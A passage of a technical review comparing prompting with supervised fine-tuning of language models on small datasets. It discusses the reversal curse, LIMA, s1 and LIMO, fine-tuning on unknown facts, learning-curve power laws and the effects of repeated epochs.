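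How well the base model uses prompts matters just as much. XLNet, T0 and GPT-2 gained little or nothing from examples in a prompt, so fine-tuning easily beat prompting. Llama models generally used prompts well, and fine-tuning's advantage shrank or disappeared. This may be why Shen and colleagues, who gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples, found prompting more accurate in most cases, while Mosbach and colleagues, who gave 16 examples to an OPT model of nearly the same size, found no such advantage for prompting. But the studies also differed in their tasks and training procedures, so the base model may not be the whole explanation.

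The tasks differ in what a model must learn. If it already knows the task, a prompt can be enough to identify it, and fine-tuning adds little. Fine-tuning tended to do better in the artificial languages and the planning tasks, where the model had more to learn. Many-label classification is an exception, since a long prompt lets the model look up a similar case. None of these comparisons tests whether a model can draw inferences from facts it first encountered in fine-tuning, which is a separate difficulty.

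The third step of the argument is therefore often true but not reliable as a general rule. Someone with 32 labelled reviews can't infer which method will do better on a particular model from GPT-3's success with prompts or PET's with fine-tuning. A tie at 32 examples is also weak evidence of what would happen with 1,000. On artificial grammars, sentence pairs and the first replies of Mistral-7B, fine-tuning gained more than prompting as the number of examples grew.

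## Does a fine-tuned model generalise from its examples as it would from a prompt?

A fine-tuned model often misses conclusions that follow from its training examples, though the same model tends to draw them when the examples are in its prompt. It can usually repeat the content of the examples, even in answer to a reworded question. The failure to draw conclusions occurs with training sets of a few dozen items and with sets of many thousands, so small size alone doesn't explain it.

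Most comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning test a model on the same kind of question as its examples, such as whether a new film review is favourable, and the two methods often do about equally well. Questions that require inference are more demanding. Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Ana Reyes directed The Lamplighter". It can complete "Ana Reyes directed" by reproducing the sentence, but to answer "Who directed The Lamplighter?" it has to make an inference, though one so simple that people hardly notice making it.

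### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact was paraphrased 30 times in each order used, which made 3,600 training documents.

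When a question had the same order as the training text, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the order was reversed, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%. Picking one of the 30 names at random would have scored about 3%. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Other training settings, another model family and a larger set of 40,000 documents made no difference. But when the researchers put a fact in the prompt, with three demonstrations of reversing a fact, even the smallest GPT-3 model was right at least 96% of the time.

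The training loss suggests why. For a sentence that puts a name A before a description B, it comes to

−log p(A) − log p(B | A)

Gradient steps therefore make B more likely after A. Answering the reversed question depends on p(A | B), which is in neither term. Berglund and colleagues sketched a similar explanation, in which an update that helps the model predict B from A need not help it predict A from B later. With a prompt, by contrast, the model can read both the name and the description when it answers.

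The researchers also found signs of the problem with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4 had been trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama models without such training had the same asymmetry.

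### A comparison with invented words

The celebrity experiment tests one kind of inference, but Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested several in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt included only a random eighth of the documents, because the model did worse with long prompts.

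Most of the datasets used nonsense words, because a model that trains on "dogs are mammals" may answer later questions about dogs from what it learned in pretraining. If it trains on "gruds are abmes" instead, it can answer only from the new data. The researchers kept the nonsense words short and pronounceable so that the model would not split them into odd tokens.

| Dataset | Training data | What the test requires | Result |
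|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 3,600 short documents | Choose the right name for a description | Prompting almost perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Comparisons | 100 facts, each in 10 examples | From "femp are more dangerous than glon", infer that glon are less dangerous | Prompting better, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | 69 examples | From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", infer that all troff are yomp | Prompting much better |
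| Hierarchy | 2,200 documents about 110 categories | Reverse facts, combine them, and make inferences about new categories | Prompting moderately better |
| "Derivatoids" | Sets of various sizes, some as small as 4 or 8 examples | Apply invented rules to mathematical expressions | Prompting better with few examples |

The celebrity test offered four names, so random guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it had learned which names tend to end a sentence, not whom the descriptions referred to. It always preferred names that had come after a description in its training data, whichever description the question gave.

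The gap was smaller on the nonsense comparisons, largely because prompting did worse. The nonsense words themselves may be the cause, since prompting also did much worse on the celebrity dataset when the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names. The experiments with nonsense words may therefore understate the advantage of prompting on ordinary text.

Fine-tuning did generalise in some cases. It did better than guessing on the syllogisms, perhaps because word association is enough to solve some of them. A model that has seen "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may rate "All X include Z" as likely without any logic, but the same association gives wrong answers if "some" replaces "all". Fine-tuning also did better than guessing on reversals within the hierarchy, where each fact was accompanied by related ones. A model that has to work out that eagles are birds from "birds include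 eagles" may get help from a separate statement that eagles have wings. The celebrity facts had no related facts to help in this way.

Neither prompting nor fine-tuning did well on the category holdouts, and prompting was hardly better than fine-tuning. For these categories the training data gave only the parent category, and the test asked for everything that followed from it. It is like being told only that a siskin is a bird and then being asked whether it has wings. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some other parts of the hierarchy, including the syllogisms, so here too the better method depended on the model.

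The derivatoids experiment tested a procedure instead of facts. One rule turns c·xᵉ into (c + e)·xᵉ⁺², so that 3x⁴ becomes 7x⁶, and another turns "sin" into "meep". The model trained on some combinations of expressions and had to transform others. Prompting did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, whereas fine-tuning kept improving. Models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, so fine-tuning seems to have done worse on small datasets because it had too few examples, not because the model couldn't recombine what it had learned. The researchers called these results preliminary and fine-tuned on only three datasets of each size.

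### Writing the inferences into the training data

Since the model could draw inferences from a prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had it write them down and then fine-tuned on the result. In the local version of this method, the model sees one sentence at a time and writes out rephrasings and reversals. The prompt includes this worked example:

| Sentence | Origin |
|---|---|
| trillips are taller than zax | Original |
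| trillips have greater height than zax | Added rephrasing |
| zax are shorter than trillips | Added reversal |
| zax have lower heights than trillips | Added reversal |

In the global version, the prompt contains the whole training set, and the model links one document to the others. For example, it can combine "gruds are abmes" from one document with "abmes are rony" from another and add that gruds are rony. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these additions outperformed plain fine-tuning on all the datasets of facts, and in many cases outperformed prompting too.

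The method also enlarges the dataset. One sentence has become four, so 100 comparisons would become 400, and the global version adds a longer passage of reasoning for each document. Nobody has to write or label the additions, which helps someone with little data. But this is not evidence that the small original dataset was enough for fine-tuning.

The gains may also be narrower than they look. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the hierarchy experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 7,140 documents. Augmentation helped with reversals that could not be inferred indirectly from other facts, but they thought this was most likely because the added text contained the test questions themselves. They then tested a second set of facts, which the model had learned by fine-tuning without augmentation. Augmenting the first set gave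 no measurable benefit on the second, so the model had learned more conclusions without getting better at drawing them.

*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) found a similar gap with only 75 training items. Each was an invented piece of news, such as the definition of "addiplication" as (x + y)·y. Five questions on each item tested whether a model could work out its consequences, such as that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with three billion or more parameters answered well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it.

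The researchers then had the model write questions about each news item and answer them with the news in its context. Fine-tuning on these questions and answers brought the larger models close to their prompted scores in mathematics and coding, but gains on other topics were smaller. In a 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on paraphrases helped little, so extra text was useful mainly when it stated what the news implied.

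The layout of the extra text also mattered. If each training example began with the news and continued with the question and answer, the model learned almost nothing. Park and colleagues' explanation is that, with the news in its context, the model already assigns the right answer a high probability, so the loss is low and the gradient changes the model little. Lampinen and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect. Their augmented documents worked better when split into single sentences, so that the model could not use one version of a fact to predict the next.

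### Newer models and larger datasets

Chaudhry and colleagues also repeated the celebrity test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking the model to produce the name itself. Plain fine-tuning failed even when the model had 16 attempts at each question. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports reversal scores near zero for Gemma-3 4B after ordinary fine-tuning. Both models date from 2025, so these results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

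The number of training documents can be misleading, because many may repeat the same few facts. Berglund and colleagues' 3,600 documents described only 90 celebrities, and their 40,000 documents only 300. Coda-Forno and colleagues provide a better test of dataset size. They trained a small model from scratch on 20,000 facts, which linked 1,000 entities by 20 relations. All but 200 of these facts appeared in both directions, giving the model almost 20,000 examples of how facts reverse. With ordinary next-token training, it still could not reverse the remaining 200.

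Making the model predict the missing direction did help. Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on text in which each sentence appeared twice, first with some words blanked out and then in full. When the blank hid the name, the model had to predict the name after seeing the description. This raised reversal accuracy to 45.0% on the celebrities and 16.7% on the nonsense comparisons. Accuracy stayed at zero if the blanks never covered the name. Measurements inside the model suggested that it stored the two directions as separate entries and did not derive one from the other.

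Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, supplied the missing direction more directly by training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping units such as names intact. This doubles the amount of training text. They note that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and some may never appear in the other order. More text helps only if it includes the direction the questions will require.

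Reasoning before answering is another way to address the problem. Chaudhry and colleagues rewarded the fine-tuned model for correct answers, training it to write out relevant facts from memory before it replied. It could then combine them much as it would combine facts in a prompt, and on syllogisms it did about as well as prompting. Unlike augmentation, this skill carried over to the second set of facts. On pure reversals, the model listed celebrities and recalled each one's description until it found a match, so it used facts only in the direction it had learned them. This sometimes worked, but accuracy on a single attempt stayed low and well below prompting.

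### Can one instruction replace a hundred examples?

*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) claims in its subtitle that an "instruction is worth 100 examples when finetuning LLMs". The instructions were short computer programs that turn one whole number into another. A model normally learns such a procedure from example inputs and outputs. Cook and colleagues instead trained a model on the code alone, then asked it to work out the result for a given input without the code in the prompt.

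Qwen3-14B first needed to learn how code relates to results. In the first stage, it trained on 100 programs with 30 worked examples of each. In the second, it trained on the code of 100 other programs, without examples. It then gave the right answer for the second set of programs 37% of the time on average. Either stage alone achieved little. Training on one program's code in the second stage worked about as well as training on up to 100 worked examples of it.

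The single instruction is a small dataset only if the 3,000 first-stage examples are left out of the count. The comparison with models trained on worked examples is fair, since those models had also been through the first stage. But the result applies to models prepared in this way, and the same learning from one more instruction should not be expected of an unprepared model. Even after both stages, the models followed the programs less reliably than when the code was in the prompt.

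An instruction can also correct for a lopsided set of examples. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned invented ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When its training examples favoured certain shifts, it did worse on the others. Training on code for the ciphers gave more consistent results across shifts, and combining the code with the lopsided examples worked best. Someone with a few unrepresentative examples might gain more from stating the rule than from collecting more examples of the same kind, provided the model has learned to turn rules into behaviour.

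Without that preparation, whether a model follows an instruction can depend on how it is worded. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on instructions to give particular answers to particular questions. The models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when the question came before the answer in the instruction, but less than 7% of the time when the answer came first, even though the training set included 1,000 instructions with matching examples.

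### Fine-tuning on new facts

Training a model on facts it doesn't know can also make it worse at using facts it does know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions about real people, places and works by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They asked the model each question using ten prompts with four demonstrations each, took 17 answers from each prompt, and counted the fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

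The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Further training taught it the rest and made it worse on the test. The researchers summarised the pattern in a formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

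K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model now answers correctly, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training facts are unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. With such a set, accuracy fell by that much, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

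The training and test questions had no people, places or works in common, so the model was not confusing two facts about the same subject. The harm also spread to other types of question, so that training on locations the model didn't know could cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts, much as the fine-tuned model in the celebrity test kept choosing names from its training data.

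Stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the damage. Replacing the answers in those examples with "I don't know" also worked. The model then declined about 40% of the test questions, and its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8% however long it trained. These results come from one model and one size of training set, so they don't show how much harm 32 new facts would do. They suggest that fine-tuning is better at bringing out existing knowledge than at adding to it.

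The choice of examples also affected how well training brought out that knowledge. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% from training on facts it always got right. The easiest examples did little to help the model with facts it was less sure of.

### Training on prompts that contain examples

In-context fine-tuning trains a model on prompts that contain demonstrations, with the aim of adapting the weights while keeping the flexibility of a prompt. Earlier researchers trained models this way on many tasks, then gave them a new task without further training. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* instead applies the method to a single task with few labelled examples.

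A small dataset yields many more training prompts in this format. With four demonstrations per prompt, 32 film reviews can produce about a million combinations of demonstrations and final review (32 × 31,465), before counting different orders. But they all use the same 32 labels, so the variety can teach the model to use demonstrations without adding new information about film reviews.

Fine-tuning on the wrong prompts can also erode a model's ability to use demonstrations. In the translation tests in *Contrast Matters*, models fine-tuned with random demonstrations made even less use of a prompt demonstration that closely matched the input than models fine-tuned without demonstrations. A random demonstration seldom helps with the final input, so training on them does little to preserve the model's use of demonstrations.

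Similar demonstrations preserve the skill, but a small dataset may not contain any. In the tests on database queries, there were so few labelled examples that the "most similar" ones were often almost as unrelated as random ones. The researchers therefore sometimes added a paraphrase of the final input along with its answer. As with the written-out inferences, the model then trained on more text than people had labelled.

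Demonstrations in the prompt at test time can also make up for a small training set. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on a random 5% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, did about as well as models fine-tuned on all of it when both were given demonstrations. Someone who can use longer prompts may therefore be able to label less data. However, test scores obtained with demonstrations can hide what a model failed to learn from the smaller training set.

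## When have small fine-tuning sets been enough, and how small were they?

Small fine-tuning sets have been enough mainly when the model could already do most of what the task required. Researchers turned a pretrained model into a reasonable chat assistant with 1,000 examples, and got a model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics to solve competition-level problems with 817. When a model had to learn a new skill, its performance often kept improving as the training set grew into the thousands of examples. When it lacked the facts needed to answer a question, training it on other questions hardly helped. Whether a small fine-tuning set is enough, as the fourth step of the argument claims, therefore depends on what the model has to learn from it.

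### A style of answering

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers usually correct this with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with good responses. By 2023 some instruction-tuning datasets contained millions of examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples.

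"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" took 750 of its 1,000 training examples from the web, including highly rated answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, how-to articles from wikiHow and short fiction from Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They deliberately varied the prompts but kept the answers in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant.

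Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's reply as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues explained the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough. The idea resembles task recognition, except that the examples change the model's weights.

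The best evidence that a model has most of its abilities before fine-tuning comes from an even smaller set of 30 dialogues. The original 1,000 examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model trained on them failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers tested it in conversation. They added the 30 dialogues and retrained from the pretrained model. The new model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues could hardly have taught a model to understand conversation, so it must have had most of that ability already.

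The 43% in the comparison with GPT-4 includes ties, and crowd workers preferred GPT-4's reply in the other 57%, so the result is less impressive than it may sound. Of the 50 prompts whose replies the researchers examined closely, 43 had a training example in a related format. LIMA failed on 12% of those 50 prompts and on 20% of 20 prompts without a related example, so unfamiliar formats were not much harder. Training on 13 examples about harmful requests worked less well, as the model still responded unsafely to four of ten prompts with malicious intent.

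The gap between LIMA's 1,000 examples and the 32 film reviews is also much wider when measured in tokens. Each review has a one-word answer, so fine-tuning on all 32 gives the model 32 words to predict. The LIMA answers contain about 685,000 tokens, based on the average lengths that Zhou and colleagues report.

### Access to an existing skill

In early 2025, two groups tried similarly small datasets on mathematical reasoning. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had developed and instruction-tuned, and trained it on problems with long worked solutions, called reasoning traces, in which the writer tries approaches and checks the results. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 hard problems for high-school students.

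Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace for each. Discarding failed and badly formatted items left 51,581. They then removed every question that either the 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could already answer, which left 24,496. From these they sampled 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with longer traces.

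Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. It raised the AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0% and the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 84.0% to 92.6%. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning made it keep checking its work and raised the AIME score further, to 56.7%.

An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. They explained the result by arguing that pretraining had exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning and that fine-tuning "just activates it". It is hard to see how a model could have learned new mathematics from a set in which almost half the solutions were wrong. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a follow-up, s1.1, replaced the Gemini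 traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1. The grader accepted 63.0% of the solutions in that version.

The group also trained on other selections from the same pool. For this comparison they limited the length of the reasoning, which slightly changed some scores.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 selected examples | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 |
| 1,000 examples spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 |
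| All 59,000 examples | 53.3 | 92.8 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the selected set beat the random one by four problems, and the full pool beat the selected set by one. The researchers' 95% interval for the second difference runs from the full pool being 13 points worse to 20 points better, which is too wide to show that 1,000 examples were as good as 59,000. On MATH500, which has many more problems, the choice of examples made little difference, and a random 1,000 gave most of the improvement.

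In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 problems chosen from tens of millions. They first removed problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those on which the strongest reasoning models often failed. The solutions came from people and several AI models. The researchers studied the correct ones to identify what made a solution good, and selected for clear structure, explained steps and frequent checking.

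The model's AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its MATH500 score from 79.4% to 94.8%. It also improved on tests unlike its training data, such as graduate-level science questions (48.0% to 66.7%) and Chinese exam problems, although the training set contained no Chinese. Muennighoff and colleagues measured a starting AIME score ten points higher for the same model. They took one attempt at each problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16, so small differences between the two papers' scores mean little.

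Ye and colleagues compared their 817 examples with two much larger sets. Training the same model on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts gave an AIME score of 50.2%, and training on 100,000 from NuminaMath lowered the score to 6.5%. This shows that a large set of unsuitable solutions can do harm, but the sets differed in their problems and in how the solutions were written, so we can't conclude that 817 examples are better than 100,000 of the same kind. In a controlled test with 500 problems, training on the best-written solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst-written ones.

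In the most informative experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a different base model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. This earlier model had the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5, and the main difference was that Qwen2.5 had better pretraining data, especially for mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% on AIME, lower than Qwen2.5 had scored before any of this training. So 817 examples were far from enough for Qwen1.5, though they had been enough for Qwen2.5.

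Both groups also needed much more than the final training set. Muennighoff and colleagues generated 59,000 traces and tested two models on the questions to find 1,000 examples. Someone with only 1,000 questions can't select this way and would probably get a result closer to that of the random set. Performance also hadn't reached its limit. In Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison, a model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on AIME. They left open whether 1,000 examples could match that score.

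### Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues base their claim that a larger set would add little on a separate experiment with a smaller, seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained it on increasingly large sets of Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT rate its replies for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The ratings stayed level even when the dataset was 16 times as large, but they rose when the training data had better answers or more varied prompts.

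Helpfulness ratings may not reflect improvements in accuracy, since a fluent reply can be wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used standardised tests with objective answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of several sizes on increasing numbers of examples. Performance in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning kept rising with the number of examples, following a power law. Fine-tuning also made the models better at using new knowledge in multi-step reasoning. The researchers concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis was "at best, an over-simplification".

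Their results made the question how well a model uses a skill, rather than whether it has it. A pretrained model may already solve some equations and still improve over thousands of examples. This steady rise is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' plateau if readers judge mostly style, which a model picks up early, while the tests measure skills that take longer to improve.

The s1 and LIMO results revived the claim in 2025 and extended it from style to reasoning. Ye and colleagues added two conditions: the model must already have the relevant knowledge, and the examples must show it how to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning. They argued that task difficulty alone does not determine how many examples are needed. The Qwen1.5 result supports the first condition. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same s1 model, restates the stronger conclusion that reasoning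 ability is latent in the pretrained weights.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", and that supporters relied on three different kinds of evidence: small datasets, small changes to the weights, and methods that steer a model without training it. It proposes a definition based on how long a program must be to reach a given performance with the model's help. In its experiments with SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, much shorter programs were enough to reach the same strong performance after post-training (the training stages that follow pretraining).

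Under this definition, a skill can be superficial even if fine-tuning needs many examples to bring it out, because a short program can be hard to find. The new version of the hypothesis is clearer but less useful to someone deciding how many examples to label.

In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) still repeat the simpler claim that small, carefully chosen datasets can rival large ones, and describe it as a recurring finding. They credit the hypothesis to Kirstain and colleagues, but that team found that many tasks benefit greatly from more examples.

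### How loss falls as a dataset grows

Researchers often describe a fine-tuning learning curve with the formula

L(n) = L∞ + A·n^(−β)

n is the number of training examples, and L(n) is the loss on held-out data. L∞ is the loss that would remain however many examples of this kind the model trained on. The other term is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and β sets how fast it shrinks as n grows.

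With β = 0.3, ten times as many examples multiply the reducible loss by 10^(−0.3), which is almost exactly half. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples therefore halves it, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000. The second halving takes 9,000 new examples instead of 900 and lowers the loss by only half as much. With a smaller β of 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes 1,024 times as many examples instead of about ten times as many.

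The first curve below has a floor of 0.5 and β = 0.3. The second has no floor and β of about 0.11.

| Training examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with a floor of 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Loss with no floor | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

An experimenter who trained only on 100 and 1,000 examples could not tell whether the model was approaching its limit, because the same two results could fit a curve that levels off or one that keeps rising. Small runs can show that more data helps, but estimating how much it would help takes runs at several sizes.

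The formula also doesn't specify how much data is enough. That depends on what loss the user can accept and on how loss relates to the quality that matters. If a reply only has to sound like an assistant, a small dataset may be enough to reach an acceptable loss.

### Reading a passage and recalling a fact

Kirstain and colleagues measured learning curves for 12 tasks by fine-tuning Google's T5 model on 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 examples, with five different training sets for each number of examples. They used four sizes of T5, from 77 million to three billion parameters. This version of T5 had been trained only on unlabelled text, so no earlier fine-tuning had prepared it for the tasks.

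The table compares the scores of the 800-million-parameter model with those of GPT-3 given up to 64 examples in its prompt. RTE tests sentence inference and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions; both are part of SuperGLUE. SQuAD 2 requires finding the answer in a passage or recognizing that it isn't there, and DROP often requires arithmetic on the numbers in a passage. The last two tests ask factual questions without a passage.

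| Test | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 68.2 | 72.9 | 79.1 | 86.3 | 72.9 |
| BoolQ | 65.0 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| SQuAD 2 | 39.4 | 55.3 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 69.8 |
| DROP | 23.8 | 26.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Natural Questions | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 71.2 |

On the first four tests, a model with less than 0.5% of GPT-3's parameters outperformed it after fine-tuning on 512 or 2,048 examples. But 32 examples were not enough on any of them, and the SQuAD 2 score doubled between 32 and 2,048, so testing only 32 examples would have led to a serious underestimate of fine-tuning. The researchers note that people wrote questions for the original SQuAD dataset at about one a minute, so 480 examples take one working day.

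On the two tests of factual recall, 64 times as many examples made almost no difference. The training questions were about other facts, so T5 could learn from them how to answer but not the answers themselves. Larger models, which retain more of their pretraining data, did much better. Scores on TriviaQA roughly doubled from 250 million to 800 million parameters, and again from 800 million to three billion.

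Kirstain and colleagues then checked whether this came from the format or from the particular datasets. They gave the T5 model with 800 million parameters one set of questions in three forms and measured the overlap between its answers and the right ones. As the training set grew from 32 to 2,048 examples, the score rose from 64.6 to 79.4 when the model had a passage to search, from 55.2 to 70.3 when it had a list of possible answers, and from 9.6 to 11.8 when it had only the question. The researchers traced that last gain to answers that appeared in both the training and test sets.

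One explanation is that a model can learn strategies such as elimination from a few examples and apply them to new questions. A model asked to choose the capital of Micronesia from Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir can rule out Rome and Tokyo without knowing that the answer is Palikir, but it would need to know the answer if the question listed no options.

How many examples are enough therefore depends on how much of the answer the input contains. A film review contains the evidence for its label, which is one reason small sets can work well for sentiment classification. A model fine-tuned on the same number of question-and-answer pairs about a company's products wouldn't learn about products missing from those pairs.

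### Fresh examples and repeated passes

If a dataset can't grow, its owner can still train on it for more epochs. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of that choice. Its three authors work for Baseten, a company that sells model services, and the four datasets came from Baseten customers' tasks in security, property leasing, customer support and documents. The smallest training set had 5,000 examples, so the results don't show what happens with only a few hundred.

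O'Neill and colleagues found that fresh examples helped throughout the range they tested. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss on held-out data by about 20% on the leasing task and 8% on the security task, with similar reductions for Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They fitted a power law to model size but not to the number of examples. If the loss floor were zero, β would be about 0.2 for leasing and 0.08 for security, and a higher floor would make both values larger. So even two business tasks for the same models can have very different learning curves.

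Repeating the same examples was a poor substitute for adding new ones. For every task and model tested, held-out loss with 5,000 examples reached its minimum by about two epochs, then rose until training ended at eight. On the harder tasks it rose by 40% to 120%. With the same number of training steps, using 10,000 different examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

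However, the loss was a misleading guide to performance on the task. An AI judge that applied each customer's criteria rated the models trained for eight epochs at least as highly as those trained for two. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues had found that LIMA's loss on held-out text rose during training while its replies improved, so they chose the final version by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

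O'Neill and colleagues also ran IFEval, which tests whether a model follows general instructions. Scores fell with more epochs in about half of the cases. In one of the steepest declines, a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters, fully fine-tuned on the support task, scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. LoRA did not prevent these declines any better than full fine-tuning. Training on one task also lowered performance on the other three.

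An AI model revised each training answer until it passed the same evaluation that later graded the fine-tuned models, so the judge's scores aren't independent evidence that the models did the tasks well. This overlap should matter less for the IFEval result, since the training data wasn't written to pass that test.

These findings suggest that a model fine-tuned for many epochs on a small dataset might do its own task well but lose other abilities. The study found that a model with 1.7 billion parameters overfit faster than larger ones, but it did not test whether datasets of 32 or 100 examples make the damage worse. LIMA shows that a model can train for many epochs and still converse well, but its 1,000 prompts were much more varied than a set of support tickets.

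### Training examples that a model fails to learn

A model may still get some of its training examples wrong after training has finished and the loss has stopped falling. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that about 15% of training examples across ten datasets remained unlearned in Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models.

To measure this, the researchers turned each training example into a multiple-choice question, with the original answer as the correct option. They had the fine-tuned model answer each question repeatedly and counted an example as unlearned if fewer than a fifth of the attempts were correct, which with five attempts means none were.

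The 15% could be too low, because a model that guessed independently among four options would get at least one of five attempts right about 76% of the time. The test would therefore miss most of the examples on which a model was only guessing. The 15% could also be too high, because the models had trained on written answers and not on multiple-choice questions, so some may have learned an answer but failed to pick it from a list.

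Xue and colleagues identified five causes. The base model may lack knowledge that a training example depends on, or it may strongly favor an answer that contradicts the example. Two examples in the dataset may contradict each other. Later training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, or the model may not train long enough on rare and complicated patterns. They tested each explanation by applying a remedy and checking whether accuracy improved.

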